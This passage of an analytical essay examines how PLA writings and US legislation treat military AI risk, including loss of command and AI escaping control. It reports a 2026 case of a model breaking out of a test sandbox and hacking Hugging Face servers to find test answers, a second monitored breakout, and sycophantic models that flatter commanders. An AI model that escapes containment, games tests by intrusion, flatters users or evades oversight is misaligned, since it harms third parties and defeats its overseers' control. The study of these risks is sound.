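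Some of the most dramatic warnings are about foreign AI. Wang and colleagues report that when Google loosened its limits on military use in 2025, an official PLA social media account warned of "immeasurable risks to the world" and of opening Pandora's box. The quoted lines do not describe any way AI could escape its owners' control, though their language is dramatic enough to fit the escape reading.

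### How the faults arise

Complaints about data appear in all three studies. A model learns from recorded data, and China has not fought a war in over four decades. Some authors in Bresnick's study object that the PLA's data comes from exercises without the scale or intensity of combat. If, for example, the pilots who play the enemy always turn away after launching a missile, a model trained on those exercises will predict that real enemies will turn away too, and it may make this mistake with high confidence. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy make the more basic complaint that the navy keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it.

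War would supply more data but not necessarily better data. The Chinese authors Takagi cites point out that intercepted messages and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels showing, for example, which lorry carried missiles and which carried rice, and the enemy is trying to make the two look alike. They also worry about bias in the training data, whether accidental or deliberate. Wang and colleagues found that data problems are particularly troublesome under water, where sensors are poor and there are few datasets.

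A model with good data may still be opaque. A neural network arrives at its answer through a very large number of numerical weights, which an officer can't read as reasons. He may be unable to tell whether the network recognized a tank or only the kind of field where tanks stood in its training pictures. The Chinese authors Bresnick read conclude that soldiers may distrust and ignore advice they can't check, or may rely on it too much, a habit known as automation bias. The Chinese scholars whom Wang and colleagues read add that a machine can make errors no human would make, and that users overlook such errors because they're hard to imagine.

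PLA Daily authors explained in 2023 that ChatGPT only predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, so it gives more or less random answers about military matters the data didn't cover. In 2024 and 2025, PLA researchers were looking for ways to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

Enemy deception makes the other faults worse. An enemy can make small changes to an image so that a model misreads it, or feed a headquarters fake signals, maps and videos. It can also corrupt the training data months before the war. One pair of authors cited by Wang and colleagues concludes that AI might change the nature of the fog of war instead of dispersing it. Most of these attacks cause malfunction, as painted decoys do. Some of Bresnick's authors also fear capture, in which attackers could gain control of computer systems.

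The same authors doubt that testing can cover every situation an autonomous weapon may meet. Several want manufacturers to test each part on its own before linking the parts, but a drone that behaves well alone can behave differently in a swarm.

Escalation is harder to classify, because it can happen even when each machine works as designed. Suppose one navy's software sees foreign drones turn towards a ship and switches the ship's radar to targeting mode. The other side's software treats a targeting radar as preparation to fire and sends more drones. Ten minutes later, one of the programs recommends shooting first, before any minister has heard about the encounter. Takagi's authors fear that the speed of operations can outpace political leaders and cause crises to "spiral out of control". In this example, people have lost control of the crisis, but neither system resists correction. Switching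 both systems off would end the danger, though neither navy will want to go first.

Escalation can also start from a malfunction. Bresnick found authors who worry that a biased algorithm could raise a false alarm, and others who think opaque models are too risky for nuclear command or early warning. Shi Haiming and two co-authors, cited by Wang and colleagues, raise a political concern about what a rival government will do with machines that obey it. They warn that autonomous weapons will lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic country", which in Chinese usage generally means the United States.

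### The model that agrees with its commander

In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The article called this a "severe threat" and judged it far more dangerous in the armed forces than in daily life. Liu reports that the article attributed the fault to how developers train models and to feedback from users.

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone programming it to. Developers commonly have people rate its answers and then train it to produce answers that score well. People tend to like being agreed with, so the chatbot can raise its score by agreeing, even when the user has the facts wrong.

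A commander might believe that the enemy will land on a northern beach, while his intelligence reports are evenly split between north and south. He asks an AI model how strong the evidence for the north is, and it gives a confident summary that omits the southern reports. He then asks for a war game, and it tests only versions of a northern landing. Each answer makes him more certain, although the answers only reflect what he already believed. The PLA Daily article calls this an "information cocoon", in which the model distorts assessments, ignores alternatives and validates choices the user has already made. The article predicts more miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence work and war games.

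The four-question test classifies the cause as malfunction, because the developers wanted accurate answers but their training produced agreeable ones. The model doesn't resist correction. If anything, it gives way too easily, and it would be just as supportive if the commander changed his mind and announced a southern landing. The harm can spread to every headquarters that uses the model, but it will take a different form in each because commanders have different prejudices.

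Switching the model off is a less complete remedy than it would be for a broken radar, because the commander still believes in the northern landing afterwards. He is also the person least likely to want it switched off, since its output keeps confirming his view. This resembles loss of command, but the commander still makes every decision, relying on output that repeats his own beliefs, so malfunction remains the better label.

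An AI safety researcher might object that PLA Daily's example is more serious than this suggests. The model bends the facts because training rewarded it for doing so, and the drone software came to treat a recall as an obstacle in the same way. The PLA Daily article therefore recognises an important part of how escape could come about, which is that training can instil a tendency that nobody asked for and that users may not notice. The other part is a system that gains something by avoiding correction and acts on it. Nothing in Liu's account suggests that the article considers this possibility, and the article's complaint is that the machine is too compliant.

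Some authors in Takagi's sample also come close to a safety concern without raising it. They expect that AI will upgrade itself at high speed and fight in ways that defy human common sense. Many AI safety researchers would find rapid self-improvement alarming, but in Takagi's account it is part of AI's appeal, as a way to create new forms of war that an opponent can't follow. That alarm is easier to find in PLA Daily's article on AGI.

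### What the remedies assume

Most of the remedies proposed in the journals are technical. The authors Bresnick reviewed want algorithms that learn from small samples, simulated data, tamper-proof blockchain records, common standards and dedicated test sites. Those reviewed by Wang and colleagues add courses for officers and displays that make a sensible choice easier. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a broader conviction behind such proposals. According to Dahm, a retired US naval intelligence officer, the PLA believes it can limit the harm from human or machine error by building command and control into the design of systems and the plans for using them.

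Control that designers build in beforehand works only if the machine stays the way they left it. That assumption is reasonable for a missile but questionable for software that has learned to defeat its instructions. Few people who expected such software would rely on built-in control, so the remedies support the reliability reading at least as well as the complaints do. This evidence is somewhat weaker because engineers propose the same remedies for nearly any problem.

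Keeping a human in the loop is different, because more accurate software does not make it unnecessary. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, cited by Wang and colleagues, argues that AI models can't take responsibility for what they do, so units need clear rules on who is accountable. Even a model with perfect data and no enemy in its network could not take responsibility, so this objection is closer to the claim Lim examines, that AI cannot replace commanders.

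## The command reading: fear that decisions will pass from commander to machine

The command reading rests on objections that better engineering could not answer, like Liu Kui's about responsibility. A PLA Daily article from 31 December 2024 mixes such objections with technical complaints. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reported in January 2025 that the article objects that AI is a black box and that its answers lack originality. Engineers may one day fix both problems. But the article also objects that AI has no self-awareness and can't take responsibility for its decisions. It recommends that humans plan and AI execute, and that commanders make the final decisions.

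At least one writer separates the fear of losing command from the fear of malfunction. In a May article, PLA Daily (2020) lists "reliability risk" and "autonomy risk" separately. Reliability risk covers poisoned data, enemy intrusion and the accidents that become more likely when many AI systems meet on one battlefield. Autonomy risk is the possibility that human supervision will weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactical planning up to strategic decisions. The two categories overlap, because the author also fears that autonomous decisions will lead to misjudgement, and a machine that never misjudged would remove that worry.

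Concern about command in Chinese doctrine comes from both the belief that people decide wars and the rule that the Communist Party commands the army.

### People as the "decisive factor"

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) connects the belief to Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the "decisive factor" in war. Some of the Chinese authors cite this teaching directly. The study covers 52 articles, 69% of them from PLA Daily, and 34 of the 52 discuss humans and machines working as a team, usually with the human in charge.

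Most of the reasons these authors give are weaker than their conclusion. They argue that people will still design and build the weapons, but a worker who builds a missile doesn't choose its target. They argue that war is a contest between people, but a machine might become good at predicting what will make people give up. They also argue that machines can't match human ingenuity, which is a claim about technology and may stop being true. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite one 2019 article by Li Minghai both for this last claim and for the prediction that AI will take people out of the loop. Li based the prediction on the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

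Some writers believe that people would decide wars even if AGI existed. If the reasons above were the only ones for this belief, a good enough machine would settle the matter, and the belief would be no different from the reliability reading. *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025) reports that a PLA Daily article argued that deterrence depends on human judgement, which AGI would lack. Other researchers linked to the PLA expect AI to make deterrence work better.

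The PLA also has an institutional reason to keep people at the centre. One author in the CNA study writes that intelligent machines can't imitate the PLA's history of beating stronger enemies with flexible tactics. Another counts political conviction and heroism among the strengths that let a weaker side win. Pollpeter and Kerrigan observe that AI could reduce the value of indoctrination and willpower, which the PLA has long claimed as advantages over its rivals. The PLA puts so much work into its soldiers' convictions that it would have mixed feelings about a war that machines could win without such convictions.

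The need to decide quickly conflicts with this belief. PLA Daily (2021) published estimates of how long armies needed to observe a target, make sense of it, decide and act. The time fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. Drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war did it almost at once. The article calls decisions that rest only on a commander's experience dull and slow.

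Many PLA thinkers have responded by softening the belief. Iida found that they expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers sharing command and making up for each other's weaknesses. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, judges the PLA's approach "relatively pragmatic" compared with the American and NATO debates. The PLA looked for arrangements that would bring an advantage in battle and did not treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement.

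Kania's finding is probably the best evidence against the command reading, since an army that cared above all about who decides should be less flexible. Supporters of the reading can answer that a commander who gives a machine authority over air defence remains in command and can take that authority back. That answer works only if someone could take it back in time, which is doubtful when an engagement lasts a few seconds.

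### The Party's command of the army

Chen explains in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". A machine that could start an operation by itself would break this rule even if it fought well.

*The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022), a short review in *Frontiers in Big Data*, treats the Party as central to Chinese caution about AI. The PLA sees military ethics as a political matter, so behaving ethically largely means following the Party's guidance. But anyone who launches an autonomous weapon gives up control to the software at some point, and Metcalf writes that current PLA doctrine does not accept this. The PLA therefore has to "square the circle" by reconciling its desire for what autonomous weapons can do with the Party's demand for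 absolute control of the army.

The argument is plausible. The Party has trained everyone in the chain of command, from the commission down to a missile crew, and can promote, watch or arrest them. It can rewrite a program but can't use fear or loyalty to control one.

But Metcalf's evidence is thin. The review rests on a handful of Chinese publications, and Metcalf acknowledges that none discusses the Party when dealing with the ethics of military AI. They give other reasons for human control. In a 2020 PLA Daily article, Wu and Qiao worry that blame for a smart weapon's mistake will spread among its designers, producers, managers and users until nobody can assign it. In a debate the newspaper printed in March 2021, Liang expects unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting. Hong replies that humans must keep the "right to fire", citing the law of war and the civilians killed by American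 drones.

Metcalf suggests that the Party's role may be so obvious that authors leave it out. That could be true, but if silence about the Party counts as evidence of concern for it, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Metcalf also reads a 2021 paper by researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology as consistent with Party control, because the researchers favour weapons that combine human and machine judgement. But every work the paper cites is foreign, so they may have taken the idea from the foreign debate about "meaningful human control".

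The Party's rule may even favour AI. Mayer reads *The Science of Military Strategy 2020* as presenting AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions instead of delegating them, and suggests that senior leaders could use it to monitor operations in detail. Xi's concentration of power already runs counter to the delegation that PLA doctrine prescribes, according to *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), from the German research institute SWP. The command reading tends to equate the authority of commanders with that of the Party, but a program that reported every battalion's movements to Beijing and sent back orders would weaken the colonels and strengthen the Party.

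### Lim's count of PLA Daily articles

Lim has the best figures on which of these authorities PLA Daily defends. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026, then searched their full text for Chinese terms related to AI, command and Party control. This left about 57,000 articles, which Lim sorted by theme using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases.

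An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". Because nobody sorted the articles by hand, Lim treats the counts as a measure of how often the paper frames the issue in a certain way. The method could count an article that merely describes a foreign weapon with a human in the loop and miss one that makes the point in unusual words.

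| PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| Articles that assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 |
| Share of AI articles that assert it | 4.7% | 6.1% |

Lim emphasizes that assertions of the commander's authority increased 3.4-fold, but much of this increase reflects the growth in writing about AI. If the share of AI articles that make this assertion had stayed at its 2018 level, the paper would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025. Greater volume therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and a greater tendency to make the assertion accounts for the other 36. Among articles that link AI to command, the share barely changed, since the number of those articles also roughly tripled.

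A steady share is still useful evidence, because AI improved enormously between 2018 and 2025. If PLA Daily's writers had objected only that machines weren't good enough, we would expect them to have objected less often by the end. They didn't, and their reason stayed much the same. In 2018 an author called humans the "leading factor" in war, and in 2025 another argued that AI can't settle who holds authority because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A defender of the reliability reading could answer that AI was still too weak for war in 2025, or that the sentence had become a stock phrase. Lim concludes only that the institution is committed to the position, not that its officers sincerely believe it.

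The wording of these articles seems at first to count against Metcalf's theory. Lim found that they defend human command in operational language, about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, well over 20 times as often as in the language of Party control. But Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio. Professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA, and an argument in operational language can still serve a political purpose, such as protecting the officer corps from encroachment by algorithms or politicians. The ratio would also be high in almost any military newspaper, because it is hard to write about command without mentioning commanders.

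Chinese officers have had reason to feel that AI is encroaching on their role. Since about 2015, China's leaders have complained that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Kania lists these failings, which are known as the "five incapables". Drawing partly on procurement records, three American researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may look to AI to make up for such officers. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, and no article in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's earlier study proposed AI as a remedy for the five incapables.

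In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Xi was removing the kind of commander that PLA Daily calls irreplaceable. An officer who writes that no machine can take over a commander's responsibility may be worried about being removed by Xi as well as being replaced by a machine.

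PLA Daily would not print that thought openly, and Lim found a similar gap in its coverage of data. About 340 articles connect AI with the quality of its data, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet no article points out that officers who fear a purge have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that military AI would then learn from the exaggerated reports. Lim leaves open whether the writers don't see the problem or can't mention it. If they can't, the same limit may help explain why they so rarely mention the Party in their arguments about command.

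### The AI commander in the laboratory

In 2024, news reports described a Chinese AI "virtual commander" that engineers led by Jia Chenxing had built at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defense University in Shijiazhuang. Chen reported that it held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA but was "strictly confined to a laboratory", and the headline used the word "cage" for this confinement.

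EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes a program that stands in for senior commanders, who are too few to take part in every simulation, and makes decisions without human interference. By default it behaves like a calm and experienced strategist who recalls similar situations and quickly makes a plan. The engineers can give it another temperament, such as the aggression of Peng Dehuai, who commanded Chinese forces in the Korean War, or the caution of Lin Biao. They also limit its memory, so it has to discard some of what it knows when the memory is full.

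The engineers limited the virtual commander's memory to imitate the limits of a human commander, though a reader worried about escape might see the limited memory and the laboratory as containment. The abstract of *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) does not mention containment. It describes a practical problem for the PLA, which has trouble running simulations of joint campaigns without people because they lack a commander able to make decisions. According to Chen, the team called the project a "viable" way to deal with the promise and risk of military AI, but the "feasible solution" in the abstract is to the bottleneck in running simulations without people.

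Confining the virtual commander to the laboratory fits the command reading better. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, and connects this with the principle that the Party commands the gun. EurAsian Times attributes that principle to the paper, though the abstract doesn't mention it. On this reading, the virtual commander can act as a general in a game because no real soldier has to obey it. Outside the laboratory, it would be usurping a general's authority, even if it did nothing its makers disliked.

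The Chinese artificial commander may also be confined to simulation because it was written to play a general there and has no use elsewhere, so no rule would be needed to keep it there. Such programs have existed since at least 2001, when *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues) described an American war simulation whose artificial commander had an adjustable leadership style. Without evidence that someone wanted to put the Chinese program in charge of real troops and was refused, its confinement is weak evidence for the command reading and almost none for the escape reading.

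### An AI that obeys

One way to test the command reading is to imagine an AI that raises none of the fears in the other two readings. Suppose the PLA had a planning system that made better decisions than any general, never broke down, kept intruders out and stopped as soon as anyone told it to. PLA researchers do look forward to a "command brain", though NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect.

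The doctrine of the responsible commander would still forbid the PLA from putting this system in charge. If the system ordered a brigade to hold a bridge and most of the brigade died, nobody could court-martial the system, and the general who had switched it on could truthfully deny giving the order. The Party's rule would forbid the system from starting any operation that the Central Military Commission had not authorized. The rule might not forbid a system that only carried out Xi's instructions.

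An author can therefore insist on human command without believing that AI will resist its operators. Foreign analysts should not treat the sentence "AI cannot replace the commander" in PLA Daily as evidence that the PLA fears AI will escape human control.

But a rule can protect against dangers its writers never considered. If launching a missile requires two officers with keys, software that had escaped human control would have to deceive or persuade both of them. Officers who still plan operations themselves can switch off a planning system that behaves strangely and carry on without it. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that human beings, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If both countries keep to this agreement, it will protect against an AI that escapes as well as one that gives bad advice.

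Some Chinese authors may have feared both that commanders would lose decisions to machines and that AI would escape human control. In a statement carried by PLA Daily in March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode accountability and could lead to "technological runaway", and he called for human primacy. In a 2019 article that Metcalf cites, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science listed unclear accountability for mistaken strikes alongside a superintelligence that might enslave humanity. One author in the CNA study, who wants commanders at every level to make decisions personally, writes that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". That could refer to machines escaping human control or to machines killing on a huge scale on their owners' orders.

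The motive behind a rule still affects how much protection it gives. A rule meant to make someone responsible requires only an officer's signature, which does little to prevent escape if the software controls what the officer sees. Rules about command also apply mainly to the use of force, so they would do little to stop a program from copying itself onto a supply unit's servers.

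## The escape reading: military texts that describe AI beyond human control

Few military writings suggest that AI itself might escape human control, but some Chinese and American ones do. The most important Chinese example is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which filled a page of PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. The American examples include a law, a proposed amendment, a report by a former navy secretary, and a story that an air force colonel told in London and then had to correct.

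Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the PLA's National Defense University, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. They are in its joint operations college, where Jia Chenxing's team built the virtual commander. Hu is about as established as a PLA academic can be. He held the rank of major general, and Xi signed the order for one of Hu's decorations. He has spent much of his career on military software and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. By 2020, his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

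### What Rong and Hu ask about control

The authors spell out the Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in English letters. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so by using "AGI" they evidently mean a machine as capable as people. They think it will change war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

The passage on control comes in a section about deterrence. Rong and Hu first ask whether an army can give AGI the authority to fire. Withholding it would make AGI a much weaker deterrent, but granting it would let machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. Rong and Hu also mention a study in which language models playing a war game suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. Up to this point, their worries are about command and reliability.

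Then they suppose that AGI may one day surpass people, and ask whether people will still be able to supervise it. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, as saying he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They add that some research teams doubt that humans could supervise a superintelligent AI. They end the passage by asking about a powerful future AGI, "can we truly control it?"

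Better engineering would address the usual PLA complaints about AI, but not the danger Hinton describes. A drone that mistakes aid lorries for fuel trucks becomes safer as its software improves, whereas if Hinton is right, improvement creates the danger. The PLA Daily writers in Takagi's sample feared machines that understand too little, but Rong and Hu are asking about a machine that understands more than its supervisors do. Their question is the best evidence that somebody senior in the PLA has considered escape.

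Hinton has since named one exception to his rule, a mother who lets her baby control her. The exception depends on the mother caring about the baby, and AI researchers hope to achieve roughly that kind of care through alignment. Rong and Hu also call for alignment, writing that AI can become a creative tool or a partner but must be "aligned" to human values. The quotation marks are in the Chinese original, and the article's English translator takes such marks as a sign of a borrowed term.

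They use the word "aligned", which comes from AI safety, but the reasons they give for human control in the same paragraph have little to do with escape. One is that people may misuse AI in moments of passion or impulse, which the translator finds a strange argument for leaving people in charge. The other is that AI trained by humans will always have some bias.

Rong and Hu's account only partly fits escape when judged by the four questions that separate it from other kinds of lost control. The machine's own superiority causes the loss, which fits escape. The possible harm also has no fixed limit, since Rong and Hu imagine that AGI's command of language could overturn the whole of human civilization, even without consciousness. But they never describe an AGI that resists correction, and they don't discuss whether switching it off would help. A general might lose command simply because his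 planning system is too fast or too complicated for him to supervise, but the system may still stop when he tells it to.

### How much weight the article can bear

Rong and Hu mostly ask questions about control. The claims in the passage belong to Hinton and to unnamed research teams, and Rong and Hu add only the remark that the matter deserves deep reflection. This could be a habit of style, because the article is organized around questions. But they answer several of the others, denying that AGI will make war disappear and rejecting the view that it merely improves existing weapons. They leave the question about control open, perhaps because they don't know the answer, or perhaps because an army newspaper would hesitate to print "no". A reader can conclude at most that they thought the danger serious enough to put before PLA officers.

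Much of the material is also second-hand. Besides Hinton, Rong and Hu draw on the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey and Plato. They credit the war-game study to Cornell University, but the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions, and Cornell only hosts the website where they posted the paper. Press reports often made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu may have relied on them.

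Rong and Hu may be sincerely concerned even though they borrowed the argument. American officials who worry about AI escaping human control also mostly learned of the idea from a few scientists. It matters more that Rong and Hu propose no test for an AI that might evade supervision, no independent way to shut it off and no research on the problem.

They advise the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, studying it to avoid falling behind and strengthening oversight to avoid being caught unaware. They write that the first priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it. Many people who build AI also fear it and hurry to develop it, so this combination of fear and haste is not suspicious in itself. But the most urgent threat in the article's closing lines is an enemy that controls its AGI well enough to attack with it.

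In PLA Daily's afterword to the article, the editor Ye Chaoyang does not address control, writing instead that nobody can halt technological development and that whoever sees its direction clearly will be better placed to win. The translator found no visible follow-up to the article. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writing on AI turned to more practical subjects, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The review by Wang and colleagues, which covered the months around the article's publication, also found little attention to uncontrolled AI.

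Besides Rong and Hu, specialists at the Academy of Military Science wrote in 2019 of a superintelligence that might enslave humanity, and the defence ministry's spokesman warned of "technological runaway" in March 2026. The idea of AI escaping human control has therefore appeared in texts from at least three parts of the Chinese defence establishment over seven years. PLA authors know of it and can publish it, but three scattered mentions don't show that it guides what the PLA does.

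### Chinese comment on the escapes of 2026

In July 2026, the American company OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test and attacked another company. *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”* (崔, 2026) describes the incident in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper of China's science ministry. To measure how well its model GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, OpenAI turned off the model's safety limits and put it in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. The model found an unknown flaw in the sandbox and got online. It inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into the platform's servers, carrying out more than 17,000 automated actions in one weekend. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* adds that a more powerful, unreleased model also took part.

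This was an escape in the sense defined earlier, though a limited one. The model defeated its makers' containment barrier without an intruder steering it. A second breakout shows that an off switch can still work. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox while trying to identify the author of a blog post. *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 12 minutes and that staff ended the training run within about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training of its newest model.

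Chinese civilian institutions commented at length. On 5 August the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning, *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026). It opens with lines the ministry made up for the model, including "Rules? Those are just there to be gotten around" (translated by the newsletter Sinocism). The ministry warned that AI will actively evade and dismantle safety rules to finish a task, and that the consequences could be unthinkable if this spread to government, finance or energy. The warning describes escape much more clearly than anything in Rong and Hu.

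The ministry's remedies were far more ordinary. It advised people not to type identity numbers into AI tools, to limit app permissions, and to keep secret files off the internet. It also pointed out that American commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, and that the investigators had turned to a Chinese open model they could run themselves. The Party's newspaper, People's Daily, drew the same lesson in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), which called for countries to cooperate so that AI always remains under human control.

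Some of the civilian experts explained why an AI would work against its operators at all, which Rong and Hu had left out. Huang Wenhong, a researcher quoted by 崔, said that the OpenAI model had no conscious wish to exceed its authority but had the ability and a "motive", which came from the task. Zeng Yi of Renmin University suggested on state television, in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), that AI had picked up unscrupulous methods from the internet, and that people had not calibrated its values well enough to rule them out.

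One of the dangers they raised is military. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University, quoted by Guangming Daily in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (2026), warned that a state whose networks an AI has entered may be unable to tell an accident from sabotage. If an American company's test model escaped and broke into a Chinese shipyard that builds destroyers, the company would apologize and call it a testing error, but the officers responsible for the shipyard would have to decide whether to believe that.

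Web searches for July to December 2026 turn up no article by a PLA author on the escapes, though confirming that PLA Daily ignored them would require reading every issue since July. Zhang Xicheng's November article in PLA Daily, published four months after OpenAI's announcement, did not include losing control of the machines in its list of problems. If the PLA did stay silent, censorship is an unlikely reason. State media were covering the subject freely, and a story about an embarrassed American company and a helpful Chinese model would have suited an army newspaper. The PLA may have regarded the incidents as a matter for civilian agencies, or as a problem with other people's AI.

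### The committee that Congress ordered

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a provision of the U.S. Congress's annual defence authorization act, requires the country's most senior officers to think about AGI. It orders the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The under secretary for policy, who helps to review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, is not on the list, although the secretary may add people.

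Congress requires the committee to draw up a policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and for limiting the risks. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop ways to defend against their use of it. The law doesn't define AGI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version defined it in roughly the usual way. A bill from the previous summer, *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress kept the bill's deadline but chose a vaguer name.

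The clause on human override comes closest to addressing escape. It requires the committee's strategy to assess how advanced AI will affect commanders, including their oversight of operations and "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical, policy or other means. A neighbouring clause calls for guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse. An override would help against malfunction or escape, but Congress placed it in a clause about commanders, so the main concern seems to be loss of command. A committee that took escape seriously could still use the clause to ask whether an override would work on a system that was trying to defeat it.

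It is not clear whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material up to 30 June 2026 showing whether the department had set it up on time or held a first meeting, and nothing published since appears to settle the matter. The department does not have to announce either. The law requires a meeting only once every three months, so the members may meet only three or four times before their report is due. They also have no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy principals will send subordinates, who will satisfy Congress with a report and put off the harder disagreements.

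Congress has so far pressed the committee on China. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China, in a letter published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Banks wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine the country's security practices and consider what sabotage of advanced models might look like. These questions are useful, but none is about whether the Pentagon could lose control of its own systems.

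The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The report could give the first direct evidence of what the department's leaders think about controlling AGI, or contain almost nothing on the subject. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

### An amendment that names resistance to shutdown

In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, proposed an amendment that explicitly describes AI escaping human control. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would have required the secretary of defense to review the catastrophic risks of the department's own AI. She revised the text on 23 June, about a month before OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face. The table compares her amendment with the steering committee's mandate on the four questions.

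| | Section 1535 | Foushee's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the loss of control? | Not stated, though the clauses mention commanders' oversight and misuse | The AI system's own behaviour |
| Does the system work against correction? | Not considered | Yes, it may "resist shutdown or evade oversight" |
| Does switching it off end the problem? | The committee must assess whether humans can override AI | Perhaps not, since some systems "cannot be reliably contained or terminated" |
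| How far can the harm spread? | Not stated | To other computers, through copies that the system makes of itself |
| Legal status | Law since 18 December 2025 | A proposal submitted to the House Rules Committee |

Foushee also separates escape from other ways of losing control. Her list of risks has separate clauses for weapons that select or engage targets without appropriate human judgment and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Her definition of catastrophic risk includes a loss of human control that people can't reverse "through normal technical means".

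The amendment would ban the department from spending money on any advanced AI system that could, in reasonably foreseeable use, resist shutdown, evade oversight or seriously deceive the people in charge of it, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The ban would also cover systems that could copy themselves or substantially improve their own abilities without permission. "Advanced" includes any model whose training took more than 10²³ calculations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-3 had already passed in 2020, so the ban could apply to practically every leading model. After the July escape, an official who applied the ban strictly might have had to stop buying from OpenAI. Even a Pentagon worried about escape might have opposed a ban this severe.

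Foushee's amendment would have left Directive 3000.09 unchanged. She evidently did not think a directive on weapons dealt with the problem or needed to.

The amendment was number 1143 on the list kept by the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may vote on. Being listed does not mean that the House debated or adopted the amendment, so it is evidence of what one legislator feared. Another amendment from the same month, by Representative Pat Harrigan, would have directed the Pentagon's AI chief to prepare for the national security implications of AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Those implications could include AI escaping human control, but the phrase could equally refer to China taking the lead in AI.

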